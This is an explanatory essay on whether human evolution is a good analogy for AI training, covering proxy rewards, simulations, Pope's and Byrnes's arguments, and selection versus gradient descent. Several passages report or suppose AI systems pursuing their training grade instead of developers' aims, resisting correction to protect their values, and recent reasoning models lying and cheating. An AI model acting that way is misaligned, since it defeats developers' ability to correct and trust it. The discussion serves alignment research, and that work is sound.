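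So far this only describes how minds work. People can plan, and selection could perhaps have made leaving descendants the goal of their planning. Showing why that would have been a bad design requires a further argument.

### When a taste beats a calculation

In *Information, evolution and utility*, the economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) ask why people have utility for anything other than successful descendants, when nothing else counts in evolution. Utility here is a number for how strongly an agent is drawn to something. They find that wanting only descendants would be best for an agent that fully understood how its actions lead to them, but an agent that misjudges those links does better if it also likes some of the things that usually lead to descendants.

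One of their examples works as follows. An animal finds food in a dangerous spot and either eats or goes without. If it eats, its chance of surviving to breed may be anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and it judges this chance correctly. If it goes without, its chance is always one in three. The animal doesn't know that, and its guess is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It values surviving to breed at 1 and failing at 0, and a taste for food adds a fixed bonus to eating. So it eats whenever

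chance if it eats + taste > guessed chance if it goes without.

Samuelson and Swinkels calculate that the best taste is 1/3. The table compares an animal with this taste to one with none, for three finds.

| Chance of breeding if it eats | Better choice | Eats, with no taste | Eats, with a taste of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Go without | 20% of the time | 53% |
| 0.5 | Eat | 50% | 83% |
| 0.8 | Eat | 80% | 100% |

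The taste makes the animal eat more often when it shouldn't, as the top row shows. But a mistaken meal lowers its chance of surviving to breed by at most about 33 percentage points, while a mistaken refusal can lower it by about 67, and most finds are worth eating. Over all possible finds, the animal with no taste survives to breed 50 per cent of the time and the animal with the best taste 52.5 per cent. If the taste is so strong that the animal always eats, the rate falls back to 50 per cent. An animal that had no taste but knew the true odds of going without would reach 55.6 per cent.

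Selection could in principle have raised the animal's score by improving its guess. Samuelson and Swinkels think this is much harder than changing its tastes. A mutation can easily make carrots taste a little better, and if carrots are good for you, the mutation will spread, however complicated the reason they help. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on health would take an enormous number of coordinated changes. An individual also can't find out in time which nutrients lead to healthy births. The economist Arthur Robson, whose work they cite, argues that anyone who tried to learn from descendants alone would have too small a sample, whereas meals give feedback every day.

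Their general result is that the best taste is zero only if the agent judges correctly when two options look equally good to it. When the animal in the example thinks eating and going without are equally good, eating is better by a sixth of a chance on average, so the animal needs a taste for eating. The strength of a drive therefore reflects how badly an animal would misjudge these close calls without it, as well as how important the activity is. Courtship needn't be pleasant in itself if an animal likes sex and knows which behaviour leads to it.

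The same reasoning suggests which drives will resist new information. Suppose that crossing a snake-infested swamp kills one person in a thousand and leaves the others unaware of any danger, while a poisonous mushroom kills two in a thousand and makes all the others ill. The mushroom is deadlier, but anyone who thinks it is safe will probably find out otherwise and stop eating it, while someone who thinks the swamp is safe will keep crossing it until a snake bites. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why many people stay afraid of a snake after hearing that it is harmless, while few fear mushrooms.

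Suppose the animal with the taste of 1/3 in the food example later learns the true odds of going without. It now knows as much as the best possible animal, but it still likes food, so it eats every time and its success rate falls to 50 per cent. The taste that made up for its ignorance has become a handicap. People who know a lot about nutrition and still want cake are in much the same position.

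The model explains why people would have appetites as well as a wish for descendants, but it doesn't explain why that wish isn't most people's central motive. Its animal wants to survive and breed from the start, and the taste is added to that desire. Samuelson and Swinkels even note that an animal that put no value on success would do worse.

### Simulations with evolving rewards

Researchers can watch rewards evolve in computer simulations. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) tested whether simulated creatures could learn when natural selection was the only feedback. Each creature had one neural network that chose its actions and another that judged how well things were going, and these judgements served as rewards for training the action network. A creature inherited both networks, but only the action network changed during its life. If the judging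 network rated harmful situations as good, learning made the creature steadily more likely to die. Populations that both learned and evolved survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations that did only one.

Batali and Grundy (1996) point out in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that the earlier creatures had help, because their judging network received their health and energy as inputs, and those two quantities determined which creatures reproduced and which died. Batali and Grundy's own creatures lived in three abstract worlds of 16 states each and received only a state's code number, with no sign of which features mattered for fitness. After 200 generations of one type of learner, the correlation between what the creatures found rewarding and what was good for their fitness was about 0.25, 0.4 and 0.7 in the three worlds. Learning made creatures fitter than purely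 instinctive ones only in the third world. Some of the inaccuracy was useful, because the distorted rewards encoded good strategies or made important features of the world easier to learn.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tried every reward on a long list in their simulations. This ruled out bad search as the cause of such distorted rewards there, though it might be the only reason evolution produced them. The researchers placed a creature on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Each step without hunger earned it a point of fitness, and a meal kept hunger away for one step. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty creature could not eat, and thirst returned about ten steps after a drink. The corners varied from world to world, so each creature had to learn where the food and water were during a life of 75,000 steps. It learned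 only from its reward, while they scored it on fitness.

They tested 3,240 rewards, each of which gave a value to every combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Although only hunger affected fitness, many rewards did better than the best hunger-only reward, and all of these included a penalty for being thirsty. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. The penalty had to be about the right size, because creatures that cared too much about thirst spent their time drinking and didn't eat enough.

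Their other world had two boxes, and a closed box contained food that escaped unless the creature ate it one step after opening the lid. In one version, food appeared only in the second half of a 20,000-step life, so no creature could gain any fitness before then. Of 54,000 rewards, the best made hunger slightly less unpleasant while a box was opening. Creatures with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which would have looked useless to an observer, much like a child's play. When the food came, they began collecting it at nearly their full rate, while creatures rewarded only for fitness still had to learn how to get food from boxes. If the food had never come, the same reward would presumably have kept them opening empty boxes for life.

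These worlds are tiny, and the researchers decided which features a reward could depend on, but they show that a clever designer can have good reason to give a creature a goal other than the designer's own. That partly corrects Yudkowsky's account in *Thou Art Godshatter*, which attributes the variety of human desires mainly to the stupidity of evolution. In Singh and colleagues' worlds, the limitation was in the learner. A creature that already understood thirst would have fetched water for the sake of food and would not have needed a separate dislike of being thirsty. *Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, likewise describes such rewards as a way to compensate for an agent's limited computing resources.

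### Was there anything for a desire for fitness to attach to?

If proxies make up for ignorance, a system that knows more should need fewer of them. Critics of the evolution argument apply a version of this point to language models. A mutation can make sweetness more attractive because the tongue already detects sugar. No part of an ancestral brain detected inclusive fitness, which the biologist William Hamilton worked out only in 1964, so selection had no such detector to strengthen. A language model, by contrast, has been trained on a great deal of text about kindness, honesty and what people want from an assistant, and it can describe its developers' aims quite well. Training may only need to give a concept the model already has more influence over its behaviour.

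A good objection is that our ancestors had no idea of inclusive fitness but surely understood grandchildren, and counting surviving grandchildren would have been a very good approximation. Selection still didn't make people want grandchildren above all. One participant in an online exchange found the thought of two grandchildren nicer than that of none, but the thought of a hundred worse than either, and said that a love of reading had far more effect on an ordinary day. This person believed that replacing all those motives with a desire for as many grandchildren as possible would raise fitness today and would probably have raised it in the past. If so, the lack of a concept of fitness can't be the main reason people don't pursue it.

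The critic replied that having a concept is not enough for selection to strengthen a desire. Some people must already have the desire and plan by it, their plans must work better than acting on ordinary drives, and inherited differences must affect how strongly people feel it. The first condition fails for inclusive fitness but may hold for grandchildren, in which case one of the others must have failed.

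Samuelson and Swinkels's model suggests that the difficulty lay in planning. Wanting grandchildren helps only if you can tell which actions will lead to them, and for most daily choices nobody could. A woman who decided what to eat by estimating its effect on her grandchildren would have done worse than one who ate what tasted good. We should therefore expect roughly what we see, strong appetites and a modest wish for grandchildren, even among people who understood perfectly well what grandchildren were. The model also implies that trying to maximise grandchildren would have helped less in the ancestral environment than the participant supposed, though nobody has tested this. Today, with hospitals, schools and reliable food, someone who tried to do so probably would have more descendants, but selection has had only a few generations to act on the difference.

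On this account, the grandchildren example shows that a learner can understand an aim without being motivated by it, but not that it will ignore the aims it understands. A language model needs a concept of honesty to predict what either an honest witness or a swindler will say next, so finding that concept inside the model is weak evidence that honesty guides the model's own behaviour. Training can reward behaviour that follows from the concept, and the concept will gain influence if it accounts for the rewarded behaviour better than the alternatives do.

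Training may instead produce a shallow habit that earns the same reward with less thought. The participant in the exchange expected such habits in AI for some of the reasons that apply to people, since planning uses computation and training tends to adapt existing machinery. Or an AI could learn to pursue the grade itself, because a system that understands its developers' aims may also understand how they grade it. Samuelson and Swinkels's fully informed agent does best by wanting exactly what determines its success, which for an AI in training is the grade. Experiments on trained systems are needed to find out whether they do come to pursue their reward.

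The order of events also differs between human evolution and language model training. Humans had their appetites long before they knew what the appetites were for. Developers usually train a language model to predict text first, which gives it most of its knowledge, and only afterwards reward it for behaving as they want. If proxies succeed because the learner is ignorant, training should favour them less at that later stage than natural selection did in our ancestors. It should still favour them wherever the model misjudges what its developers would approve of, so the best place for developers to look for proxies would be the tasks the model understands least.

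## Does training an AI correspond to evolution or to one person's learning?

In the analogy so far, natural selection corresponds to AI training, and human brains are the result. Over many generations, selection changes the genomes that build brains, but each person's brain also changes through lifetime learning, as experience alters its connections. Either process could be the counterpart of gradient descent, and the choice affects what the human case implies about the goals of AI systems.

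People who argue about this match biology to AI in three main ways.

| What matches what | Objective | Learner | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution is training | Fitness matches the training objective | The human species matches the network | The modern world matches use after training |
| Evolution is the search for architectures and reward functions, and a lifetime is training | The brain's own rewards and prediction errors match the reward or error that the training code computes | One person's brain matches the network | Something a person has never met matches use after training |
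| Evolution is the whole research field, and a lifetime is one training run | Fitness matches what developers want, and the brain's rewards match the training reward | A lineage of brains matches a series of models | The modern world matches conditions that the field has not prepared its models for |

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn as brains do, prefers to compare it to one person's lifetime of learning. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he sums up his view as "genome = code". His example is a program that learns to play Pac-Man. The genome corresponds to the code that engineers write to train and run the program, lifetime learning corresponds to the training, and an adult's way of thinking and acting corresponds to the trained program. Because engineers write the code,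 no process like evolution is needed to produce it.

Byrnes's main reason is that people have always designed learning algorithms themselves. Automated search is good at finding programs that are very complicated but quick to run. An image classifier, for example, has to capture what trucks look like in every colour and from every side, yet it can label thousands of pictures a second. Learning algorithms rest on a few simple principles but may run for weeks on a supercomputer, so they suit human designers better than a search that has to try huge numbers of candidates. This argument is about how developers will build a general AI. Byrnes says he has no idea whether it makes safe AI easier to build, and he expects hard problems with learned goals either way.

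Language models complicate Byrnes's picture. Gradient descent produced most of the computation inside a finished model, and the model then answers questions without further training. In both respects it resembles a brain that evolution produced. A model can also learn a new task from examples in its prompt, so one commenter compares its training to evolutionary history and its reading of a single prompt to a lifetime. Byrnes acknowledges that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned in roughly this sense, but doubts that such learning is enough for general intelligence.

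How closely a genome resembles code also depends on how much it builds into the brain directly. CuriousApe11 (2023) asked in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* why people compare the two, and Byrnes traced part of the disagreement to different views of human psychology. He thinks selection mostly designed a learning algorithm and its rewards. Tooby and Cosmides, like the psychologist Steven Pinker, give learning a smaller role, and Byrnes places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to their view. The kibbutz case suggests a mixture, since the children's genomes seem to have supplied a rule about childhood companions, while experience determined whom it applied to.

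### Separate training runs

Quintin Pope, another AI alignment researcher, uses the comparison with lifetime learning to attack the evolution argument itself. His reasoning in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) is roughly as follows.

1. A genome sets up a way of learning, including what counts as a reward. It does not directly set most of what a person comes to know or want.
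2. Selection changes genomes, and death wipes out most of what each generation's brains have learned.
3. So each brain learns afresh, from the experiences and rewards of its own life.
4. People in the ancestral environment and people today have therefore gone through separate training runs on different data.
5. Misgeneralisation requires one trained system that behaves differently in a new setting.
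6. So the difference between ancient and modern people is not an example of it.

Write "adult(ancient)" for someone who grew up in the ancestral environment and "adult(modern)" for someone with the same genome who grew up today. A proper test of generalisation would compare

adult(ancient) in the ancient world with adult(ancient) in the modern world.

The usual evolution argument compares

adult(ancient) in the ancient world with adult(modern) in the modern world,

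which changes the upbringing as well as the surroundings. Pope expects two systems with different training data to differ more than one system does across two settings. In his view, anyone who treats human history as a single training run will therefore expect AI systems to be less predictable than they are.

On this view, people come to want ice cream because when they eat it, circuits in the brain register the sugar and fat and issue a reward, which makes them more inclined to eat it again. The lesson for developers would be to avoid rewarding bad behaviour. One critic asked whether this amounts to telling them to use the right reward in the first place. Another objected that developers choose a rule for giving rewards, not each reward. If a system goes on learning in the outside world, the rule will end up rewarding things its designers never imagined, just as the reward circuits produced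 by natural selection came to reward eating ice cream.

### Meeting something new as an adult

Individuals can supply the missing comparison, because adults sometimes meet things their upbringing didn't prepare them for. Suppose a woman grows up eating game, roots and a little honey, and at thirty someone hands her a bowl of ice cream.

When someone tries ice cream for the first time, her decision to taste it comes from what she has already learned, perhaps because it smells sweet and she likes honey. Her pleasure at the first mouthful comes largely from circuits that her genome laid down, since she has not yet learned anything about ice cream. Her wish for another bowl the next day is newly reinforced. Pope's account explains that wish well, but it assumes that the first mouthful was rewarding. The response to sugar and fat that natural selection built explains why it was.

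That response did pass from the old environment to the new one without retraining. Pope is right that no ancient brain did so, but the evolution argument can be restated to say that a reward system that selection shaped in one environment gave poor guidance in another. The closest thing in AI is a reward model, a network that developers train on samples of human judgement and then use to grade another system's answers. If that system starts producing answers unlike those in the samples, the reward model may give high grades to some that people would not approve of. A system that has stopped learning does not have this problem, because new rewards cannot change it.

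A drug such as heroin separates the genome's reward system from learning more sharply. It acts directly on the brain's reward circuits, so the reward no longer depends on anything useful happening in the outside world. A person's response to a first dose comes from the genome's reward system reacting to an input that was absent during selection. Addiction develops afterwards, as the person learns from that reward.

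Contraception is a harder case for Pope than ice cream because it doesn't depend on a new taste. A woman who was thirty-five when the pill went on sale had grown up without it. If she took it, her already trained brain used a new option without first being trained to use it through rewards. Yet her goals need not have changed. She may have wanted sex and no more children for years, and the pill let her have both. In that case, she generalised well by the standard of her learned goals but fell short by the standard of fitness, because of goals she had before the pill existed.

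Pope's distinction therefore supports part of his conclusion. The difference between ancient and modern people is poor evidence that a mind's learned goals change when its surroundings do. But a mind's goals can still differ from what selection favoured without anyone noticing until a new option becomes available, which was the problem for Soares's observer of early humans.

### A billion updates in a generation

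Pope's essay is mainly about the "sharp left turn", Soares's 2022 prediction that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead and alignment won't keep up. Supporters of the idea often point to humans, whose abilities grew dramatically in a very short time by evolutionary standards. Pope thinks a difference in speed explains this growth.

He supposes, conservatively, that a brain makes two updates a second. Over a generation of 20 years that comes to

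2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates,

while selection makes one change to the species' genomes. In other animals, on Pope's account, death wasted nearly all of this learning. If human culture saved only one part in 10,000, each generation would still hand on about 126,000 updates' worth, so he puts culture at roughly 100,000 times the speed of genetic evolution. The sum treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection. Nobody has measured whether they are equal, though Pope thinks that the brain's updates are probably worth more.

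Pope sees no such wasted learning in AI. To repeat the human jump for the same reasons, a developer would have to build a learner whose objective does not include human values, give it about a billion times more optimisation than the process that designs it, and let it run without supervision. One well-known method that trains at two levels used only 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner level than on the outer one, and researchers later got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner-level computation. Pope concludes that the human precedent is no evidence about AI.

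Of his three conditions, the lack of supervision matters most for learned goals. Selection can't correct a teenager who starts to prefer chess to courtship, whereas developers can watch a training run, stop it, change the rewards and start again. But this helps only with faults they can detect, and Soares is worried about faults that don't show up in training.

### The dispute over culture

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied to Pope in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*. He argues that animals were passing on more than genes long before humans had culture. Parents teach their young, mothers pass on hormones and microbes, and beavers leave dams behind. Passing on what an animal has learned is so useful that many species evolved some way of doing it, and Kulveit finds it suspicious that such an enormous gain would have gone unused. He thinks monkeys already had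 a high-capacity channel for copying a parent, in the form of mirror neurons. These make up about a tenth of the neurons in two areas of the monkey brain, and they respond both when the monkey performs a hand action and when it sees another do so.

Kulveit offers another possible story, in which culture started a second evolutionary search that ran across many brains at once and worked faster than genes. This search found fire, language and trade between specialists. To show how much the story matters, he imagines a world in which repeating one exact string of 128 bits casts a spell that raises an ancestor's fitness by 50 per cent. Any animal that copies its parents could pass on 128 bits, so the hard part is finding the string. If human history was like that, progress could be very sudden, and the same might be true of AI. Kulveit says that nobody knows whether it was, and that Pope's argument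 depends on knowing.

The mirror neurons are the weakest part of this reply. A neuron that responds to someone else's action need not make the observer copy it, and Kulveit grants that people today learn far more than monkeys do. Cannell, who argues that the human case is a success for evolution, answered that without symbolic language none of these channels could carry much general knowledge, so each death lost more than the survivors could add. Kulveit thought this supported his own position, because inventing a code can get more through a channel without widening it, as a modem does with an old telephone line.

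Another commenter doubted that there was one sudden jump to explain. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 6,000 years ago. Pope's calculation shows how much faster culture could change than genes once people passed on enough of what they knew. It can't show whether they reached that point gradually or through a lucky invention, and Kulveit is right that a forecast about sudden progress in AI depends on the answer.

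The dispute also affects Pope's claim that each brain learns afresh. Children learn values as well as skills from adults, so modern people's training data comes partly from earlier people, just as developers sometimes train new models on text that older models wrote. This makes each person's learning less independent of earlier people's. But it doesn't bring people's goals any closer to fitness, because an idea can spread from teacher to pupil even if neither has children.

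### Evolution as the research field

Comparing evolution to the whole field of AI research keeps both levels of learning. Researchers change architectures and rewards from one model to the next, as selection changed brains, and each model then learns in its own training run, as a person learns over a lifetime. One supporter of this comparison points out that people's values differ both from what would maximise the rewards in their brains and from what would maximise their fitness. He expects an AI's values to differ similarly from what scores well in training and from what its makers were aiming for.

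His opponent in an online exchange thought the gap between an AI's values and its makers' wishes would be far smaller than the gap between human values and fitness. He said developers can specify what they want in much more detail and get feedback much sooner. The supporter answered that fitness can be seen in the number of grandchildren after about 50 years, while the biggest training runs take about five months, a ratio of 120. The opponent preferred to count the 10,000 to 300,000 years over which the familiar mismatches between human values and fitness developed, which gives a ratio between 24,000 and 720,000.

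The ratios are weak evidence, because AI systems also read and think far more in a month than a person does. It seems more important that developers can study a failed model and find out why it failed, whereas natural selection only reduced the number of copies of the genes involved. But selection had a vast number of rounds to correct failures, while a research field that moves quickly to more capable systems may have only a few before conditions change.

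### Values and rewards within one life

Even if a person's lifetime is the best match for training, the weakest conclusion of the evolution argument still holds. A learned goal can differ from the training objective, because people's goals differ from the signals that train their brains. Neuroscientists know how to stimulate the brain's reward circuits directly, but they aren't eager to have it done to themselves. Most people would also refuse to press a button that gave them bliss but killed someone they loved.

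Pope gives another example. The brain constantly trains to predict what the eyes will see next, yet nobody sits in a dark room because darkness is easy to predict. He likewise doubts that language models want to predict text well, although their training rewards this. He admits that he overclaims a little with the dark-room example, since people can come to dislike unpredictable surroundings. Byrnes told CuriousApe11 that a system trained with rewards need not have maximising reward as its goal, or even know what the reward is. He added that evolution is a perfectly good example of this, but that others would do as well.

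Such a gap between the reward and what a system cares about would be a loss if developers were rewarding exactly the right thing. But when the reward is flawed, a system that cares about something other than reward may be safer than one that pursues it. People who have never taken heroin can know that it would feel wonderful and still refuse it because of what it would do to everything else they care about. The values they have already learned lead them to avoid an experience that would change those values.

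This protection works mainly by avoidance. Someone who takes heroin repeatedly may come to want it more than work or family, so experiencing the reward can change a person's values. People keep their values because they can foresee this effect and have enough control over their lives to stay away from the drug. An AI in training usually doesn't choose its own training data. If it did, it could protect bad values as easily as good ones, and one commenter expects that a system able to guard its values against attackers would also resist correction by its developers.

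### The case for learning from human kindness

Pope and Alex Turner, who works with him on how rewards give rise to values, draw a hopeful lesson from lifetime learning. Humans are the only generally intelligent learners available to study, and many of them care about others with far less power, such as infants and animals. Genes don't specify who belongs to a particular person's family, yet crude rewards and ordinary experience lead most people to love their families. If researchers understood how people come to care about others, they might be able to build AIs that do too.

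Their evidence includes people born blind, who presumably miss any rewards that the brain gives for the sight of a smile or a baby's face. Yet as far as Turner can tell, they care about other people no less than anyone else does. If so, caring can develop even when part of the reward system is missing, so developers may not have to get every detail of a reward right.

They also see the large differences between people as a reason for hope. Selecting the most caring person out of a thousand takes only about ten yes-or-no choices, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If so little selection finds someone much kinder than average, whatever produces kindness can probably be strengthened further.

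The evidence from blindness is an impression rather than a study result. Blindness also removes only one source of social reward, since a blind baby still hears voices and feels itself being held. Studying people who lack the underlying social feelings from the start would be a stronger test. Psychopaths come closest, and according to Byrnes, psychologists who have tried to teach them to care about others have accidentally taught them to fake caring better.

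Other critics suspect that human kindness depends on circumstances an AI may not share. Anyone can fall ill or lose their position, so people have reason to support rules that protect the weak, if only as insurance. One critic doubts that someone able to crush every opponent since childhood would grow up kind. Parents do care for children who have far less power than they do, but natural selection clearly favoured feelings that support such care, and nobody has accidentally given an AI anything equivalent.

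### Why brain-like learners may be hard to align

Like Pope, Byrnes prefers lifetime learning to evolution as the analogy for AI training, but he thinks the danger is much greater. In 2023 Pope put the chance of AI doom at about 5 per cent. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, thinks that even 50 per cent is too optimistic. He expects developers to move from language models to systems that learn as brains do, with desires that come from a reward function. Engineers would have to write this function. The human one sits mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and makes pain bad and eating when hungry good.

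Byrnes is concerned that a learner can understand people thoroughly without caring about them. He imagines an observer watching a man called Ahmed stand in a queue and come away with ice cream. The observer learns what Ahmed wants and how queues work, but has no reason to join the queue unless they already want ice cream, and no reason to be pleased for Ahmed. Most humans do react to Ahmed, because inborn social drives make them care about fitting in and about how others feel. One such drive, which Byrnes calls Approval Reward, is central to his *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*.

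According to *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, a brain-like AI without human-like social drives would pursue its reward function, or something vaguely related to it, with no concern for human welfare. Byrnes is trying to work out what reward function would give an AI similar drives, and says nobody yet knows how to write one.

If Byrnes is right to compare training a brain-like AI to one person's learning, much of the danger lies in outer alignment, whereas the evolution argument is about inner alignment. Such an AI could learn its reward function faithfully and still be dangerous because the function left out what people care about. Byrnes also thinks goal misgeneralisation is a real problem, so the AI could fail in both ways.

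He is less worried about present-day language models, because they get most of their abilities in a way that has no counterpart in a human life. If the next letter of a text is "a" during the first stage of training, the model becomes more likely to write "a" in the same place. This training turns observation directly into behaviour, whereas people who watch a skateboarder don't automatically start skateboarding. They imitate him when they want to, and they are more likely to want to if they admire him.

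Byrnes uses invented figures for a hard mathematical proof to show how much imitation matters. A network with random weights might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing the proof correctly. Learning to predict human text might raise this to 0.1 per cent, training on human or AI feedback to 1 per cent, and training on problems with checkable answers to 30 per cent. On these figures, imitation accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 powers of ten of improvement. Since most of the text comes from people who have social drives, the model picks up behaviour that those drives produce.

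The invented numbers don't measure the share of imitation in any real model, but they illustrate how the disagreement depends on that share. Training on checkable answers selects for whatever methods succeed. Byrnes connects this with reports from heavy users that recent reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones, and he expects the danger to grow as such training takes over from imitation. Pope had argued in 2023 that language models and brains were already alike, since both learn mostly by prediction and then from a relatively small amount of reward. Byrnes would answer that a language model's predictions become its behaviour, unlike a brain's, and that this difference is a large part of why today's chatbots behave as well as they do.

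## How does selecting genomes differ from adjusting a network's weights?

Natural selection and gradient descent both make a long series of small changes, and under simplifying assumptions almost the same equation describes a single step of either. This similarity supports the argument from evolution to AI only if humans came to pursue proxies for fitness because of something the two processes share. If the cause was specific to how selection works on genomes, the human case is weaker evidence about AI.

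### One equation for both

Biologists predict how a population will respond to selection with the Lande equation, which Watanabe (2023), in *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures*, places at the core of the theory of how several traits evolve together:

change in mean traits = G × β.

The selection gradient β measures how steeply relative fitness rises with each trait when the others stay the same. G is a square table, or matrix, of inherited variation. Its diagonal entries give the variation in each trait, and the other entries show how far two traits vary together. For a single trait, β is also the slope of the logarithm of mean fitness as the mean trait changes, according to *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, which makes it a gradient in the machine learning sense. The gradient descent update has the same form as the product Gβ, with the step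 size in place of G and the downward slope of the error in place of β.

Suppose pollinators prefer plants with wide petals and don't care about scent, so β is 0.5 for width and 0 for scent. Let the inherited variation be 0.4 in width and 0.5 in scent, with a covariance of 0.3 because some genes affect both. In one generation, mean width rises by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and mean scent by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Scent changes three-quarters as much as width, although it doesn't affect fitness. Biologists call this an indirect response, and *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* uses the same equation to separate it from the direct response. A gradient step of size 0.4 would have raised width by 0.20 and left scent unchanged.

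The contrast is smaller than it looks, because traits resemble a network's behaviours more than its weights. Many behaviours depend on the same weights, so a change that improves one answer can alter others that nobody is scoring. The equation for how a network's behaviours change during training contains a matrix much like G, the matrix of genetic variances and covariances among traits. Training can therefore produce side effects, as selection does, though the pattern of what changes together will differ.

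*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) fits natural selection, gradient descent and many other methods into one formula. Each change is a force towards better performance, rescaled by a matrix, plus a bias and some noise. In natural selection the matrix is G. In Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent, the matrix comes from recent gradients and the bias is a kind of momentum. Frank describes the formula as a way of dividing up any change, not as an empirical hypothesis. It would hold equally well for a process that produced faithful goals and one that produced proxies.

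The Lande equation can be used to predict evolutionary change, but only under restrictive conditions. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, points out that the single-trait version relies heavily on the parents' genetic values following a bell curve, and nobody can observe that distribution directly.

### Getting a gradient out of mutations

One AI safety researcher has derived a gradient step from blind mutation. In the researcher's model, a genome is a point in a space of fixed dimension, and a fixed function scores every point. A parent splits into an exact copy and a mutant. Mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction. Only one of the two becomes the next parent, and the one with the higher score is more likely to.

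If the score rises towards the north, mutants that moved north-east or north-west are more likely to survive than those that moved south. Over many splits, the eastward and westward movements cancel and the northward ones add up, so on average the lineage moves straight up the slope.

The result also holds for larger populations if each mutation spreads to everyone or dies out before the next one appears, or if sex mixes the genes thoroughly. The researcher accepts that no real population meets all the conditions. The model leaves out new species, learning within a lifetime, and genes that spread at the expense of others in the same genome. Its fixed score also rules out cases like Sotala's trees and bushes, where a trait's fitness changes as it spreads.

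A critic objected to calling this an equivalence. Developers usually estimate the gradient from a random batch of examples, so the noise in each step depends on which examples are drawn. If every example that pushes one weight up also pushes a second one up, the random changes in the two weights will be correlated, even when the pushes average out to zero. In the mutation model, those changes are independent. The critic also argued that, by this standard, nearly any method that tries small changes and keeps the good ones would count as gradient descent, because when changes are tiny and favour no direction, only the slope of the score can give the average step a direction. The researcher replied that a more realistic model of mutation would include correlations and that such details probably don't affect the conclusions people want to draw.

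Whether the comparison holds depends on the conclusion drawn from it. Selecting genomes and adjusting weights both respond to how small changes affect the score under present conditions, so a trait gets no credit for how it would perform in conditions that haven't arrived yet. This makes a mismatch possible. How likely one is depends on which of several equally good solutions the process tends to find, which the model doesn't predict.

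What evolution or training produces may depend on the path it takes. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, notes that evolution has to build organisms step by step, which may explain why animals don't have wheels. Yudkowsky's explanation of human desires in *Thou Art Godshatter* depends on the same constraint, since he thinks the ability to plan developed on top of older rewards. Gradient descent also proceeds step by step, but Carlsmith cites 2020 results by Mingard and colleagues suggesting that, at least in some settings, it ends up with much the same networks as drawing random ones until one fits the data. If that were true of large language models, one cause of humans' proxy goals would be largely absent from AI training. Carlsmith guesses, however, that the path matters in AI training too.

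### Chance

Populations also change by chance, which biologists call genetic drift. *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics* models drift by adding a random shift to the mean traits in every generation, with variance G divided by the effective number of breeders. For petal width and 25 breeders, a typical shift is the square root of 0.4 / 25, or about 0.13, compared with 0.20 from selection. With 10,000 breeders, the typical shift is 0.006. Random shifts partly cancel, so after 100 generations the smaller population has typically drifted by about 1.3, while steady selection at the original rate would have moved it by 20.

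Genetic drift, the spread of traits by chance, makes humans a slightly worse guide to AI. A human trait that spread by chance was never a proxy for anything, so it isn't evidence of how proxies arise. But chance can't explain hunger, lust or the love of children, which strongly affected reproduction in every generation.

### Training language models by mutation

Since 2025, researchers have been training large language models with evolution strategies, which use random changes in place of a computed gradient. In each round, the computer makes copies of the model, adds random noise to all the weights of each copy and scores the copies. It then adjusts the original model's weights towards the noise that scored well and away from the noise that scored badly.

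Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used 30 copies per round on models with up to eight billion weights. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies on far smaller networks. One task was Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. The score of a model with seven billion weights rose from 31.2 to 66.8 per cent. The same model reached at most 54.2 per cent with GRPO, a standard gradient method that makes a model's better answers to each question more likely.

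Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, examined how the two methods change the weights. They trained a model with four billion weights on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension in turn. The table's Countdown scores come from separate training on that task alone, while the other rows describe the model after all four tasks.

| | Before training | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
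|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 75.1% | 74.5% |
| General knowledge | 77.5% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| Following instructions | 79.7% | 81.9% | 78.4% |
| Distance moved by the weights | 0 | 173.00 | 1.84 |
| Weights left practically unchanged | – | 2.1% | 87.7% |

The huge difference in distance comes from something very like genetic drift. If the noise had no effect on the scores at all, the model would still wander, and the square of its distance from the start would be about

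(learning rate)² × number of weights × rounds / copies per round.

Hoy and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00075 and 30 copies. For four billion weights and the 100 rounds they spent on the first task, the formula gives a distance of about 87, and they measured 87.28. After 400 rounds it gives 173, which also matches their measurement. So nearly all of the movement was random, and only a tiny part of it improved performance. Most of the random movement did not harm performance on the trained tasks. When Hoy and colleagues blended the two finished models in various proportions, the blends did about as well as the originals.

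It did harm the model's general knowledge. With 300 rounds per task, the model also became clearly worse at the tasks it had learned first. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that evolution strategies produce larger and more widespread weight changes than GRPO, and suggests that these changes cause a model to forget. Computed gradients seem to change less of what the reward doesn't measure. If accidental changes were a large part of why human goals depart from fitness, gradient training should do better.

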